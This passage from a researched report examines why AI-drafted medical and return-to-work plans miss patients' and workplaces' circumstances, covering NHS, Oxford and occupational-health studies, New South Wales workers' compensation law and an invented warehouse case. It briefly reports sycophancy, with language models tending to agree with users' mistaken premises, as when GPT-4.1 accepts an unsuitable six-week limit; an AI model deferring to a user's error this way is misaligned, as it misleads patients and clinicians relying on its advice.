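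The team compared models using an automated score based on the clinician's feedback. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.459 at medium reasoning effort, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 0.334. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0.196, and MedGemma 27B, a related model with additional medical training, scored 0.239. The medical training seems to have helped, but MedGemma still scored lower than the general-purpose gpt-oss models. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b's score fell to 0.435, partly because it raised more false alarms.

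The comparison may favour gpt-oss-120b, because the clinician reviewed that model's answers and the same model then turned the clinician's feedback into the reference lists used for scoring. It also reports only scores, so we cannot tell whether the other models made the same kinds of mistake. The secure computing environment could not run the largest models of the time, so the results are a weak guide to the best models of 2026.

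The researchers also added a line to each record giving the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black. The mean score barely changed (0.472, 0.474 and 0.471). This suggests that the model was about equally accurate for each group, although similar averages do not prove that every patient received the same advice.

### Facts that nobody recorded

The NHS records contained codes but no free-text clinical notes, and they lacked complete hospital records. One 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin prescription in her GP record, and the model recommended starting insulin urgently. She must already have been receiving it, because people with type 1 diabetes need insulin to survive. The hospital was probably supplying it through a pump. If someone had followed the advice without checking, she could have received insulin from two sources.

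Neither the model nor the clinician had access to the hospital's prescription, but the clinician worked out from the diagnosis that something was missing from the record. This kind of error can therefore be avoided even when records are incomplete, if the reader notices the gap.

It is also hard to tell from codes why a decision was made. Before the main study, the researchers examined whether codes alone could show that an earlier medication review had found a problem. Medication changed within three months after 30.8% of reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of reviews coded as finding none. The researchers concluded that they could not rely on codes to establish the right answers, so they asked a clinician to judge each case.

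A rehabilitation plan can depend on facts that are even less likely to appear in a coded record, such as whether the patient is afraid of the stairs, shares a bathroom with five people or gave up on the same exercises last year.

### Facts lost between the user and the model

Patients who use a public chatbot have to decide which facts to include. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes a randomised trial of how well this works, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital.

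The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*. They randomly assigned some to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024. A control group used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search, the NHS website or their own experience.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The Doctor, the magazine of the British Medical Association, reports that the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right next step in 56.3%. When people used the same models, those figures fell below 34.5% and 44.2%. The chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and were less likely to identify a relevant condition.

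In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, attributes the difference to people struggling to get useful advice from the models, which he says have the medical knowledge. This fits the results for identifying conditions, where accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points. It explains the results for choosing the next step less fully, because the models were wrong in more than two-fifths of cases even when they had the whole scenario.

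Participants often did not know what information the model needed, and small differences in wording produced very different answers. Many replies also mixed good and bad advice, which participants had difficulty telling apart. Someone could therefore mention every relevant fact and still choose the wrong option from the reply.

The participants were acting out scenarios, which may have affected the results in either direction. They were given the important facts, whereas a real patient may not realise that a symptom matters. But they knew only what the scenario described, so they might not have been able to answer follow-up questions that a real patient could. The trial also concerned what to do about new symptoms, so its figures do not directly apply to rehabilitation.

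### Questions that the model does not ask

The software in the NHS study had to answer in one attempt, so it could not ask for missing facts. In 42 of the 51 overconfidence cases, it proposed an action when it should have gathered more information first. These cases do not show whether gpt-oss-120b would have asked for that information if it could. Normand and colleagues recommend that future systems be able to request missing information.

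A model can ask several sensible questions and still miss the one that would change the plan. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) summarises research published in 2025 by Johri and colleagues, in which models did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions, work with incomplete information or revise a decision as details emerged. These tests predate the models of 2026, so they cannot show how well current systems handle these tasks.

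### Facts that the model has but does not use

Some of the NHS errors are harder to explain by missing information. An 84-year-old woman's prescription record included a note to stop simvastatin while she took an upcoming course of antibiotics. The model flagged simvastatin as still active and recommended stopping it immediately. A 95-year-old man had prescriptions for two similar blood pressure drugs, with a note that one was a temporary substitute while the other was out of stock. The model warned that taking both could damage his kidneys. The clinician had the same information as the model, so the model should have had both notes.

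The prompt also stated that prescribers often combine tablets of different strengths to reach a particular dose, but the model still mistook deliberate combinations for duplicates. Despite an instruction to consider whether a patient was receiving palliative care, it recommended calcium and vitamin D for a 90-year-old woman with advanced dementia who was on the palliative care register. Including a fact or a warning in the prompt therefore does not ensure that it affects the answer.

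AI plans may miss a patient's circumstances because the training text contains far more standard advice than exceptions to it. Many documents recommend an ACE inhibitor for heart failure, but relatively few describe when a frail 80-year-old should stop taking one. Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *One Patient, Many Contexts* that medical models rely mainly on statistical patterns from their training data and often fail when a patient has several conditions.

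Bedi and colleagues changed multiple-choice medical questions so that the correct answer became "none of the other answers". The questions still required the same clinical reasoning, but the AI models' accuracy fell, in some cases by more than a third, apparently because they had relied partly on recognising familiar answers. This makes it plausible that a familiar treatment can outweigh an unusual detail about the patient, but it does not show that this caused the errors in the NHS study.

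### Guidelines for one disease at a time

As with the hospital cleaner, following a separate guideline for each condition can produce a bad plan. Boyd and colleagues showed this in 2005 by combining the recommendations from each disease's guideline for a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition.

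The result was 12 medicines costing $406 a month. *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, which summarises the study, adds that she would have had to take 19 doses a day and do seven self-management tasks, while her clinician would have had 18 tasks. Some treatments also worked against each other. Anti-inflammatory drugs for her arthritis could raise her blood pressure, and hydrochlorothiazide for her blood pressure could raise her blood sugar. Most of the guidelines did not discuss how to adapt their advice for older people with several diseases.

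This has improved since 2005. *Is ‘too much medicine’ a guideline‐driven phenomenon?* reports that several guidelines now cover multimorbidity (two or more long-term conditions). But diseases combine in thousands of ways, and no set of guidelines could cover each combination separately. Access to guidelines will therefore help a model find the standard treatment for each condition, but may not help it decide which should take priority when treatments conflict.

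One patient in the NHS study had atrial fibrillation, heart failure and low blood pressure, and was taking several drugs that lower blood pressure. The model was right that the patient needed fewer of them, but it recommended stopping the beta-blocker, nebivolol, without accounting for the drug's role in controlling heart rate. Stopping it would have treated the low blood pressure but could have let the heart race, perhaps leading to a hospital admission. The clinician thought amlodipine would have been safer to stop.

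Older rule-based software makes similar mistakes. The clinician reviewed 73 patients who met a validated rule for hazardous prescribing, and decided that 22 (30%) did not need the action the rule implied. In 20 of those 22, the clinician found a different problem instead. An LLM can process the whole record, but the NHS results show that it may still give parts of the record too much or too little weight.

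### Mistakes in the request itself

Sometimes the request contains a false assumption. Suppose a runner asks a chatbot for a programme for returning to running after shin splints, but the pain comes from a stress fracture. A good programme for shin splints could make the injury worse. A physiotherapist would normally examine the leg before accepting the diagnosis, while a chatbot may just write the programme.

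The knee ligament case is a milder example of the problem: GPT-4.1 accepted an unsuitable six-week limit without comment. System designers can also introduce false assumptions. The NHS prompt, for example, required a specific action for patients whose situation someone needed to check first.

Sycophancy could make this worse. Li and colleagues say that LLMs often tend to agree with the user, which can distort their answers and influence the clinicians who rely on them. The paper mentions this only in passing and does not test it, so the evidence is weaker than the NHS study's evidence of ignored facts. Researchers could test it by giving a model the same case with a correct and an incorrect diagnosis in the request, and measuring how often it flagged the incorrect one.

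### Building context into medical AI

In a February 2026 article in *Nature Medicine*, Li and colleagues, a group led from Harvard Medical School, propose a general remedy for contextual errors. They want models to adjust to a new specialty, population, place or type of user without further training, an ability they call "context-switching". The proposal covers training data, model design and testing.

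For training, they recommend records from varied regions and health services, and conversations between patients and different kinds of health professional. They also suggest a large library of example prompts that show how advice should change with the circumstances. They want the model to detect which information is available and who is asking. If a scan is missing, for example, the model should rely more on laboratory results and clinical notes. A system might also combine several specialised models and choose between them according to the task.

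They argue that tests should measure how well a model adapts when the context changes, including to combinations of contexts that were not in its training data. They also suggest measuring practical results, such as whether patients reach the right specialist and attend their appointments.

This approach seems best suited to facts that the model has but does not use. A benchmark could present the same patient twice, once with a palliative care entry and once without, and check whether the recommendations change. Developers could then train the model on the cases it gets wrong. Data from UK practices might also teach it why someone would take two strengths of the same tablet.

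It could also improve a model's questions. Conversations between patients and clinicians contain many examples of someone noticing that information is missing and asking for it, and a model could learn from them to draw out facts that a patient would not think to mention. This would help only if the product allowed a conversation, which the software in the NHS study did not, and if the person answering knew the facts.

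The proposal protects less against a mistaken premise. Li and colleagues recognise sycophancy as a problem but do not propose a specific way to train against it or test for it. A model that adapts more readily to the user could even become more likely to accept the user's mistakes.

Better training also cannot supply a fact that nobody has collected. Li and colleagues give the example of a patient who has not followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. A clinician might remind the patient to book, without knowing that they live far from the clinic, have no transport or childcare, or cannot take time off work. The paper suggests giving the patient a personalised chatbot that would monitor symptoms at home and report to the medical team. That could help the team notice if the patient got worse, but the patient would still not have seen the specialist. Arranging transport or a telephone appointment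 might solve the problem more directly, but someone would first have to ask the patient which obstacle they face.

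## Why does a return-to-work plan depend on the workplace?

A return-to-work plan has to fit the job as well as the patient, and much of the information about the job never reaches the clinic. A surgeon can decide that someone may lift 5 kg, but whether the employer has any work within that limit depends on its stock, its roster and who else is on shift. Medical records rarely contain these facts, so an AI system that drafts the plan from a medical record will usually lack them.

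### From a medical certificate to a working week

The process usually starts with certifying what the worker can do. In New South Wales, the worker's doctor issues a certificate of capacity, which sets out how much the person can work and what they should avoid, such as heavy lifting or long periods of sitting. Somebody also has to describe the job, which the certificate doesn't cover. A job demands analysis records what workers lift, how often and from what height, along with their postures, pace, equipment and shift times. A job title is a poor substitute because one warehouse picker may handle boxes of tablets all day while another handles crates of soft drinks.

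Comparing the two descriptions shows which tasks the worker can already do. The employer can then offer suitable duties, meaning work that fits the worker's certified capacity during recovery. Examples from Carroll & O'Dea Lawyers, an Australian firm, include shorter hours, changes to existing tasks, a different role and training in new skills.

The plan then raises the hours or the physical demands in steps. It is usually wiser to raise one at a time, because if a worker's pain flares up after a week of longer shifts and heavier loads, nobody can tell which caused it. At set review dates, everyone can compare the plan with what has happened, and the doctor can update the certificate if the worker's capacity has changed.

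In *What to do if there is an injury*, the State Insurance Regulatory Authority (SIRA), which regulates workers' compensation in New South Wales, similarly tells employers to look for duties before they write the plan. It suggests a workplace assessment for employers who need help finding options, and a work trial for those who have no duties to offer. Someone still has to do this earlier work, even if an LLM can write the final schedule in seconds.

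### What each party knows and wants

Five parties usually hold part of the information. The table describes typical positions, and individuals differ.

| Party | Usually knows | Often does not know | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Symptoms, fears, the commute, and how people really do the job | Which other duties the employer could offer | To recover without losing income or the job |
| Treating clinician | The diagnosis, healing and medication | Actual loads, shifts and staffing | A safe recovery |
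| Employer | Tasks, rosters and what it could change | Medical details, which are confidential | A reliable worker and manageable costs |
| Insurer | The claim's history, payments and funding rules | Daily symptoms and conditions at the workplace | A timely return at a reasonable cost |
| Rehabilitation provider | What the worker can do when observed, and how the workplace operates | What happens between visits | A plan that all parties will follow |

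The rehabilitation provider is often the only professional who sees both the worker and the workplace. SIRA says the role covers physical, psychological and workplace barriers to recovery. However, the employer, insurer or doctor usually recommends the provider, so a worker may wonder whose interests the provider serves. SIRA requires larger employers to let workers refuse a provider or ask for a different one.

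A case conference can bring these people together. According to an article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, a conference usually includes the worker, the treating doctor, and the insurer, employer or rehabilitation provider. The employer can attend a scheduled conference but needs the worker's consent to attend a medical appointment. The consent requirement protects privacy, but it also means the doctor may hear about the job only from the worker.

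### The legal process in New South Wales

The Workplace Injury Management and Workers Compensation Act 1998 first required employers in the state to provide suitable work, according to *Workplace Injury Management Disputes in the Personal Injury Commission* (Searle, 2026). Adam Searle is a deputy president of the commission, the tribunal that hears most disputes about the Act.

An employer must tell its insurer about an injury within 48 hours. If the injury is likely to keep the person from their work for more than seven days, the insurer writes an injury management plan. The employer separately develops a return-to-work plan (locally called a "recover at work plan") with the worker. SIRA's *Guidelines for workplace return to work programs* (2021) require larger employers to appoint a return-to-work coordinator, who looks for suitable duties, prepares the plan and keeps in touch with the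 doctor and insurer. The coordinator needs authority to arrange this for the employer, but the insurer decides whether to accept the claim and fund treatment. In February 2026, SIRA's *Recovery at work insider* (2026) invited comments on a draft update of these guidelines.

A worker who can do some work may ask for suitable employment, and the employer must provide it. The work should be as close to the old job as reasonably practicable. This duty applies even while the insurer disputes the claim, and Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, lists no time limit. The worker must make reasonable efforts to return and can lose weekly payments by refusing.

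An employer's duty to provide suitable work ends when doing so is not reasonably practicable. Mondaq's *no employer obligation to provide suitable duties to an injured employee indefinitely* describes an employer that placed an employee, Mr Jenkins, in several alternative positions and assessed other roles that proved unsuitable. The employer ended his employment in mid-2020, after exhausting the reasonable alternatives.

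The Act's definition of suitable employment takes account of the worker's incapacity, medical information, age, education, skills and experience. It disregards whether the work is available and where the worker lives, so a job can be "suitable" even if nobody is offering it or the worker has no way of getting there. Availability still matters because an employer need not provide work when this is not reasonably practicable. There is no similar exception for distance, but if a doctor certifies that a patient should not drive, that restriction becomes part of the medical information, so the wording of a certificate can decide whether a difficult journey is taken into account.

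When the parties cannot agree, the commission's president can try to bring them to an agreement, make a recommendation or refer the dispute to SIRA. The president can also send an injury management consultant, or another suitably qualified person, to assess the workplace at the employer's expense. This helps when the disagreement is about what the job involves, which more paperwork may not settle.

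### An invented case: a warehouse picker after back surgery

This case and both plans are invented. A 46-year-old man collects items for orders in a warehouse. A surgeon removed part of a slipped disc from his lower back ten weeks ago. His doctor has certified him fit for four hours a day, three days a week, with no lifting above 5 kg and no repeated bending. The insurer's case manager gives an AI system the diagnosis, the operation date, the job title and the certificate. The system writes an eight-week plan, which the return-to-work coordinator checks with the worker, his doctor and the warehouse manager.

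| Line in the generic plan | What the coordinator finds |
|---|---|
| Work four hours a day, three days a week, rising to full time by week 8 | The starting hours match the certificate. The later increases exceed it, and the plan does not ask for a new one. |
| Lift up to 5 kg in weeks 1–2, 10 kg in weeks 3–4, 15 kg in weeks 5–6 and normal loads after that | Cartons weigh 3 to 18 kg, and only one in ten weighs less than 5 kg. A headset tells pickers which carton to collect but not its weight. A third of the cartons are at floor level. |
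| Do light duties on any available shift | The only light job is scanning returned parcels, between 10 pm and 6 am. The worker lives 40 km away, and no bus runs at night. |
| Continue prescribed pain relief | His tablets for nerve pain make him drowsy for several hours after the evening dose. On the night shift, he would have to drive and work near forklifts while drowsy. |
| Increase activity as tolerated | He hurt his back lifting a carton from the floor and is afraid of doing it again. He has avoided bending since the operation. |
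| Review progress in week 8 | By then he would already have spent a week or more lifting normal loads. |

Another flaw in the lifting limit is that it restricts the weight of each carton but not how many he lifts. Pickers in this warehouse handle about 100 cartons an hour. Even at 5 kg each, he would lift two tonnes in a four-hour shift.

Most lines in the plan would be reasonable for someone with a different job, but for this worker they are contextual errors.

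The night shift looks like the hardest obstacle, so the coordinator asks why the returns team works at night. Trucks bring the parcels back in the evening, but the company has two days to refund customers. The manager agrees to leave some parcels for the morning, when the worker can take a bus. The doctor certifies that the worker should not drive or work near forklifts for now. The manager needs to know these restrictions but not the name of the drug.

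| Period | Hours and travel | Duties | Before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | Monday, Wednesday and Friday, 9.30 am to 12.30 pm, by bus | Scanning parcels of up to 3 kg at a waist-high bench, sitting or standing as he prefers | He completes each shift, and any extra pain settles by the next morning |
| Weeks 3–4 | Same days, until 1.30 pm, by bus | The same work, plus brief practice with the rehabilitation provider, lifting a light carton from a waist-high shelf | The doctor reviews his medication, driving and lifting limit, and a case conference agrees the next step |
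| Weeks 5–6 | Same hours | If a new certificate allows it, one hour a shift collecting cartons of known weight from waist-high shelves, with no target speed and no forklifts nearby | The provider watches him work and asks how confident he feels |
| From week 7 | Agreed at each review | Heavier cartons, lower shelves and normal speed, introduced one at a time | A new certificate before he exceeds any existing limit |

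If his pain or drowsiness gets worse, he stays at the same stage and calls the coordinator, who arranges an earlier review.

The revised plan has no date for a full return, which the insurer may not like. It could also be too cautious. If the worker stayed at the bench for months, he might become more convinced that lifting was dangerous, so lifting practice starts in week 3. The plan also depends on the manager's cooperation. If the parcels could not wait until morning, the coordinator might have to arrange a work trial elsewhere, or the worker might have to stay off work longer.

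The AI system might have suggested moving the parcels, but the answer about refunds had to come from the warehouse, and the case manager had no reason to include it in the original request.

### Two similar offers in British Columbia

*Offering Modified Duties To Injured Workers In BC* (2026), an article for employers by the law firm Gowling WLG, describes two decisions by British Columbia's Workers' Compensation Appeal Tribunal. Neither decision concerned AI. The workers had different medical problems, but in each case the employer offered online training as modified work and the worker declined it. The tribunal had to decide whether declining affected his wage-loss benefits from WorkSafeBC, the province's workers' compensation body.

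In the 2025 decision, a worker had injured his biceps while attending an apprenticeship programme. His employer offered him online health and safety training at his regular wages from 23 October 2023. He questioned whether this was meaningful work and at first refused. After his surgeon confirmed that he could do modified duties, he accepted the offer on 9 November and completed about five months of training.

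WorkSafeBC considered the training insufficiently productive, so it paid the worker benefits while he refused it. The tribunal disagreed, finding that the training suited his physical condition and was productive because the employer's workforce needed it. It also noted that he had not cooperated when the employer tried to assess his limitations. It told WorkSafeBC to reassess his benefits, taking into account what he could have earned.

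The 2026 decision concerned a truck driver with a hernia who was waiting for surgery. His doctors had said he could not work, even sitting down. The employer still offered him full-time online training in March 2025. He declined because of his pain, his difficulty sitting for long periods and his doctors' advice. The tribunal found that he had acted reasonably and could keep his benefits.

Apart from the difference in medical evidence, the second offer gave inconsistent information about the schedule and did not make clear whether he would train at home or at the workplace. Comparing the decisions therefore can't isolate the effect of the medical evidence. Better drafting, which an LLM could easily provide, would have fixed the confusion about times and places, but full-time study at a desk would still have been unsuitable for a man whose doctors had ruled out seated work.

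### Whether changing the workplace helps

A 2015 review by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health research, examined workplace interventions, which are changes to a worker's duties, hours, equipment or working conditions, usually with the employer's involvement. In the randomised trials it combined, workers who received these interventions generally first returned to work sooner than those who received usual care. The findings were most encouraging for musculoskeletal problems, such as back pain. Workers with mental health problems also first returned sooner, but the trials did not show a clear improvement in lasting returns.

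Cochrane's 2017 review of return-to-work coordination programmes was less encouraging, finding no clear benefit over usual practice in getting people back to work. In these programmes, someone assesses the worker's needs, draws up an individual plan and coordinates the people who have to carry it out. The finding matters for systems that rely heavily on coordination, such as the one in New South Wales.

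One possible explanation is that many workers in the comparison groups already had some help with coordination. Another is that coordination makes little difference unless the employer changes something. In the warehouse case, a conference would have achieved little if the manager had refused to move any work to the daytime. Both explanations are speculative, and the reviews do not test them against each other.

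Recommendations for newer conditions often go beyond the trial evidence. *Return-to-work for people living with long COVID*, a scoping review, collects advice favouring a gradual return, flexible start times, more frequent breaks and a planning meeting before the person starts. It notes that symptoms are unpredictable, which is a good reason not to increase hours by date alone. But such recommendations do not show how much each adjustment helps.

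### What researchers have tested with AI

A brief search of PubMed, a database of medical research, found no test of AI-written return-to-work plans in real workplaces. The rehabilitation benchmark by Cao and colleagues used only case files, so it did not test whether models could fit a plan to a particular job. Other studies examined narrower tasks in occupational health, mostly with models from 2024.

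In *Comparison of ChatGPT and Internet Research for Clinical Research and Decision-Making*, Weuthen, Otte and colleagues (2025) tested whether an LLM helps people answer questions about occupational disease. Between March and May 2024, they randomly assigned 56 German doctors and medical students to use either GPT-4 Turbo or their usual sources, such as Google and medical websites. Participants worked on up to three lung disease cases, all closely based on real patients.

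The first patient was a gardener with changes in the lining of his lungs caused by asbestos. The GPT-4 Turbo group named more hazardous substances that can cause such changes, averaging 2.5 correct answers out of three, compared with 1.8 in the group using their own sources. But only 7 of the 22 people using GPT-4 Turbo correctly decided to report a suspected occupational disease, compared with 14 of the 19 in the other group. For a dental technician with lung disease caused by beryllium, 1 of 15 in the GPT-4 Turbo group chose the correct category under German law, compared with 7 of 13 in the other group.

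These results fit the idea that a model can supply general knowledge but do less well with a decision that depends on local rules. However, 14 of the 29 people using their own sources were qualified doctors, compared with 6 of the 27 using GPT-4 Turbo, which may explain part of the difference. Only half of the participants completed the third case, and the groups did not differ significantly in whether they decided to report the other two. The study is too small and uneven to show that GPT-4 Turbo made people's decisions worse.

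The GPT-4 Turbo group did become more confident. Among those who finished the study, their average rating of their own expertise improved from 3.9 to 3.4 on the German school scale, where 1 is best. The other group's rating barely changed.

Giving a model the relevant rules may help with this kind of question. *ChatGPT in Occupational Medicine* (Padovan, Cosci and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT with physicians on questions about Italian workplace safety law. The physicians scored 4.04 out of 5 for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 3.09. Adding relevant passages from the law to the request raised ChatGPT's score to 3.63. Its answers were then about as complete as the physicians', but still less accurate.

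#### Errors in occupational health documents

*Evaluating AI Speech and Text Technologies to Reduce the Administrative Burden* (Al Ghouch, 2024) tested ChatGPT-4 in the Netherlands on documents that influence a person's return to work. Fourteen doctors took part in 30 simulated consultations, with doctors also playing the patients. Speech recognition software transcribed each conversation. ChatGPT-4 then wrote a medical summary, a letter for the employer and employee, and a standard form listing the person's capabilities and limitations at work. Al Ghouch compared each document with the doctor's own version.

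The average error rate was 38.6% for summaries, 90.4% for letters and 17.5% for forms. Al Ghouch divided the number of errors by the number of items in the doctor's letter, so a letter with many unwanted additions could score above 100%. The 90.4% average therefore does not mean that only about a tenth of the letters' content was correct. Some letters must have scored above 100%, because the standard deviation was 63.4 percentage points, and with that average it could not have exceeded about 30 if every score were 100% or lower.

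The comparison also treated the doctor's version as correct, so some "errors" in the summaries were details that the patient had mentioned and the doctor had missed. But in one case, the doctor had restricted only the employee's energy capacity, and ChatGPT-4 added a limit on night shifts and a need for simple, separate tasks with few distractions. Such a letter could lead an employer to withdraw a job that the person could do. Many letters also included medical information, despite an instruction to leave it out.

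The lower error rate for forms may be misleading. Each form had 68 items, and most people had no limitation on most of them, so ChatGPT-4 could get many items right by marking them normal. It still got an average of 12 items per form wrong. Al Ghouch accepts that the error rate might have been higher for items where a restriction applied, which are the ones an employer needs when choosing duties.

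ChatGPT-4 drafted each letter in under half a minute on average, compared with 3.4 minutes for a doctor. For the forms, the difference was only 1.4 minutes and was not statistically significant. Checking the drafts would take up some of the time saved, but the study did not measure how much. Al Ghouch worked for the occupational health company involved in the research, a conflict of interest acknowledged in the thesis.

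#### Finding unusually long sick leave

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Early Detection of Anomaly Work Injury Cases* (2026) tested whether AI could choose which cases need a senior manager. The researchers used records from a company in Hong Kong that handles about a fifth of the region's work injuries. They gave each model the worker's age and occupation and a short description of the diagnosis and accident, and asked how long the sick leave should last. They repeated the request three times. The most accurate version used the longest answer as the limit and flagged a case when the actual leave exceeded it.

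In one example, a 51-year-old packer strained her back lifting a basket of bread. GPT-4o predicted 14 days off work in all three answers. She took six days, so the system did not flag her case.

Across 85,541 cases, GPT-4o classified 81.8% correctly. It found 96.3% of the unusual cases, missing 847, and wrongly flagged 14,751 ordinary ones. By these figures, about 40% of the flagged cases were ordinary, as were about 73% of all cases. A system that flagged no cases would therefore have been about 73% accurate, but it would have missed every unusual case.

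That detection rate may overstate how well the system works. The researchers refer to expert-verified labels, but they also describe the length of sick leave as the only consistent sign of an unusual recovery. The system used sick leave to flag cases, so if the labels also depended partly on sick leave, the test was easier than it appears. The study did not compare the system with human coordinators.

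GPT-4o was much worse at predicting how long a particular person would be away. Its predictions were off by about 72 days on average and were usually too long. The researchers concluded that these errors were too large for practical use and recommended the system only for flagging cases. An insurer or employer would have little basis for using such a prediction as a return date.

The system also cannot flag a case until the leave has lasted longer than expected, and a flag does not show the reason for the delay. The paper's definition of an unusual case includes severe injuries and possibly exaggerated claims. The warehouse picker could stay at home for weeks because the only light job was at night, and his case would look much like these in the data. A manager would have to contact the workplace to tell the difference.

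#### Studies of job choice and clinical records

Lange, Koutsouleris and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Job Recommendations for People With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hospital discharge summaries from 450 patients with a schizophrenia spectrum disorder and 50 people without a psychiatric diagnosis. Each model recommended three jobs per person. Choosing an occupation differs from planning a return to a particular employer, whose shifts and duties a discharge summary is unlikely to describe.

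*Large Language Models for Clinical Data Extraction in Workplace Injury Rehabilitation* (Shah, Abel and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for testing whether four LLMs can find important facts in the records of injured workers in Ontario, including job demands, changes to a person's work and barriers to returning. The protocol describes this use of LLMs as unexplored, although the Hong Kong study had already used injury records for a different purpose. The first stage will use 50 records from a back and neck programme, and human reviewers will provide the correct answers. By August 2026, the team had not opened any records or applied for ethical approval. It expects to submit its results for publication in 2028.

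## What does professional judgement add, and when should it override AI advice?

A professional can learn things about a patient that the AI system was never given, and can adjust the plan accordingly. But recordings of consultations show that doctors often overlook a patient's circumstances too, and researchers have known since the 1920s that simple statistical rules can predict as well as experts or better. A professional therefore needs a better reason than experience alone to override AI advice.

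### Noticing, asking and changing the plan

Saul Weiner, a physician, and Alan Schwartz, a medical education researcher, have studied contextual errors by observing consultations. They treat contextual judgement as a sequence. The clinician notices a "contextual red flag", a clue that the patient's circumstances may be affecting their care, then asks about it and, if the answer reveals a relevant circumstance, changes the plan.

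Suppose a man's diabetes was under control but has recently got worse. His doctor asks what has changed, and he explains that he has moved to the night shift and finds it hard to take his medication on time. Together they work out a schedule that fits his new hours. A doctor who had not asked might have raised the dose, which would do little for someone missing doses.

*Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013) lists ten areas in which such circumstances arise: access to care, social support, competing responsibilities, relationships with health professionals, skills and abilities, emotional state, money, cultural beliefs, spiritual beliefs and attitude to illness.

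A doctor can respond kindly to a patient's circumstances without adapting the treatment to them. If a patient with high blood pressure mentions that life has been hard since he lost his job, the doctor may sympathise and then renew a prescription the patient can no longer afford. Some methods of scoring consultations would count the sympathy as patient-centred care. Weiner and Schwartz's method gives credit only if the doctor deals with the cost of the drug.

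### Actors in the waiting room

In a study published in 2010, Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues sent actors posing as patients to 111 internal medicine doctors. The actors made nearly 400 visits between April 2007 and April 2009. According to Medical Xpress (2010), the practices were in Chicago and Milwaukee, and the team created an identity, medical records and insurance details for each actor. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors.

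The actors played four scenarios, each with one clue that the patient's circumstances mattered and another that suggested a medical complication. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* gives the example of wheezing that gets worse at night, which should prompt questions about acid reflux. Both clues were always present, but if the doctor asked about them, the actor might reveal a complicating circumstance, a medical complication, both or neither.

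Doctors followed up 63% of the medical clues and 51% of the contextual ones. When neither clue revealed a complication and standard care was enough, their plans were error-free in 73% of visits. That fell to 38% when there was only a medical complication, 22% when only the patient's circumstances called for a different plan, and 9% when both did. Failing to ask explains only part of the errors involving patients' circumstances, because doctors asked about half of the contextual clues. Many must have heard the answer and still not changed the plan correctly.

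The 78% figure comes from only four scenarios, and the researchers designed every visit to contain an opportunity for error, so it does not estimate how often doctors make these errors in ordinary practice. The study does show that experienced doctors can provide good standard care and still do badly when the standard plan does not fit. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* reports that doctors who overlooked the contextual clues were also more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median extra cost of $231 a visit.

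### Do adapted plans work better?

For the 2013 study, Weiner and Schwartz's team used real patients. At two clinics for US military veterans, 774 patients agreed to carry hidden recorders into appointments with 139 resident physicians (doctors in specialist training), who had consented in advance. The researchers looked for clues such as missed appointments, uncollected prescriptions or worsening diabetes, and found 548 in 403 appointments.

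The doctors asked about 177 of these clues (32%). They asked about 44% of the clues involving diabetes but only 17% of those involving missed appointments. The recordings confirmed 208 circumstances relevant to care, through either the doctors' questions or the patients' own remarks. The doctors adapted the plan to 123 of them and failed to do so for the other 85 (41%). The true failure rate was probably higher, since the study would have missed any relevant circumstance that the doctor didn't ask about and the patient didn't mention.

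The team then followed the medical records for up to nine months, and assessors who did not know how the doctor had performed judged whether the original problem had improved. Results were available for 157 of the 208 circumstances. The problem improved in 71% of cases with an adapted plan and 46% of the others. After adjusting for factors such as the doctor's year of training, Weiner and colleagues found that the odds of improvement were 3.7 times as high with an adapted plan, although the 95% confidence interval was wide (1.2 to 11.4).

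Regrouping the published results by type of problem shows where the difference arose:

| Original problem | Improved with an adapted plan | Improved without one |
|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments | 11 of 13 (85%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| High blood pressure, diabetes or uncollected prescriptions | 43 of 51 (84%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| All other problems | 14 of 32 (44%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |
| Total | 68 of 96 (71%) | 28 of 61 (46%) |

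Adapted plans seem to have helped mainly with keeping appointments and following through on care. They made almost no difference in the middle group. One reason may be that any fall in blood pressure counted as an improvement, and people chosen for a high reading often have a lower one next time. All 17 patients in the blood pressure category improved, whether or not the doctor had adapted the plan. The groups are small, and the original analysis did not divide patients this way, so the pattern is only suggestive.

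The study also could not show that adapting the plan caused the improvement. Doctors may have adapted plans more readily when the problem was easy to solve, and those patients might have done better anyway.

*Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program*, a later study in the same field, supports the same conclusion. It covers 4,496 recordings made between 2017 and 2019. Clinicians asked about 55% of the clues to patients' circumstances. Before they received feedback on their recordings, they addressed 67% of the circumstances that came to light. With feedback, the odds that they would ask about a clue rose by about half.

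*Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* tested whether software in the patient record could help clinicians take account of patients' circumstances. Care plans adapted to those circumstances were again associated with better outcomes, with about twice the odds of improvement. But the original problem improved in 42.6% of cases with the software and 48.5% without it, and after adjustment the software had no significant effect on outcomes beyond its effect on plans. Prompting clinicians to consider a patient's circumstances may therefore not be enough to improve the patient's health.

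### Information that a text request does not contain

In rehabilitation, much of what a professional adds comes from being with the patient in person or from knowing the area. Someone has to gather this information before a text request can include it.

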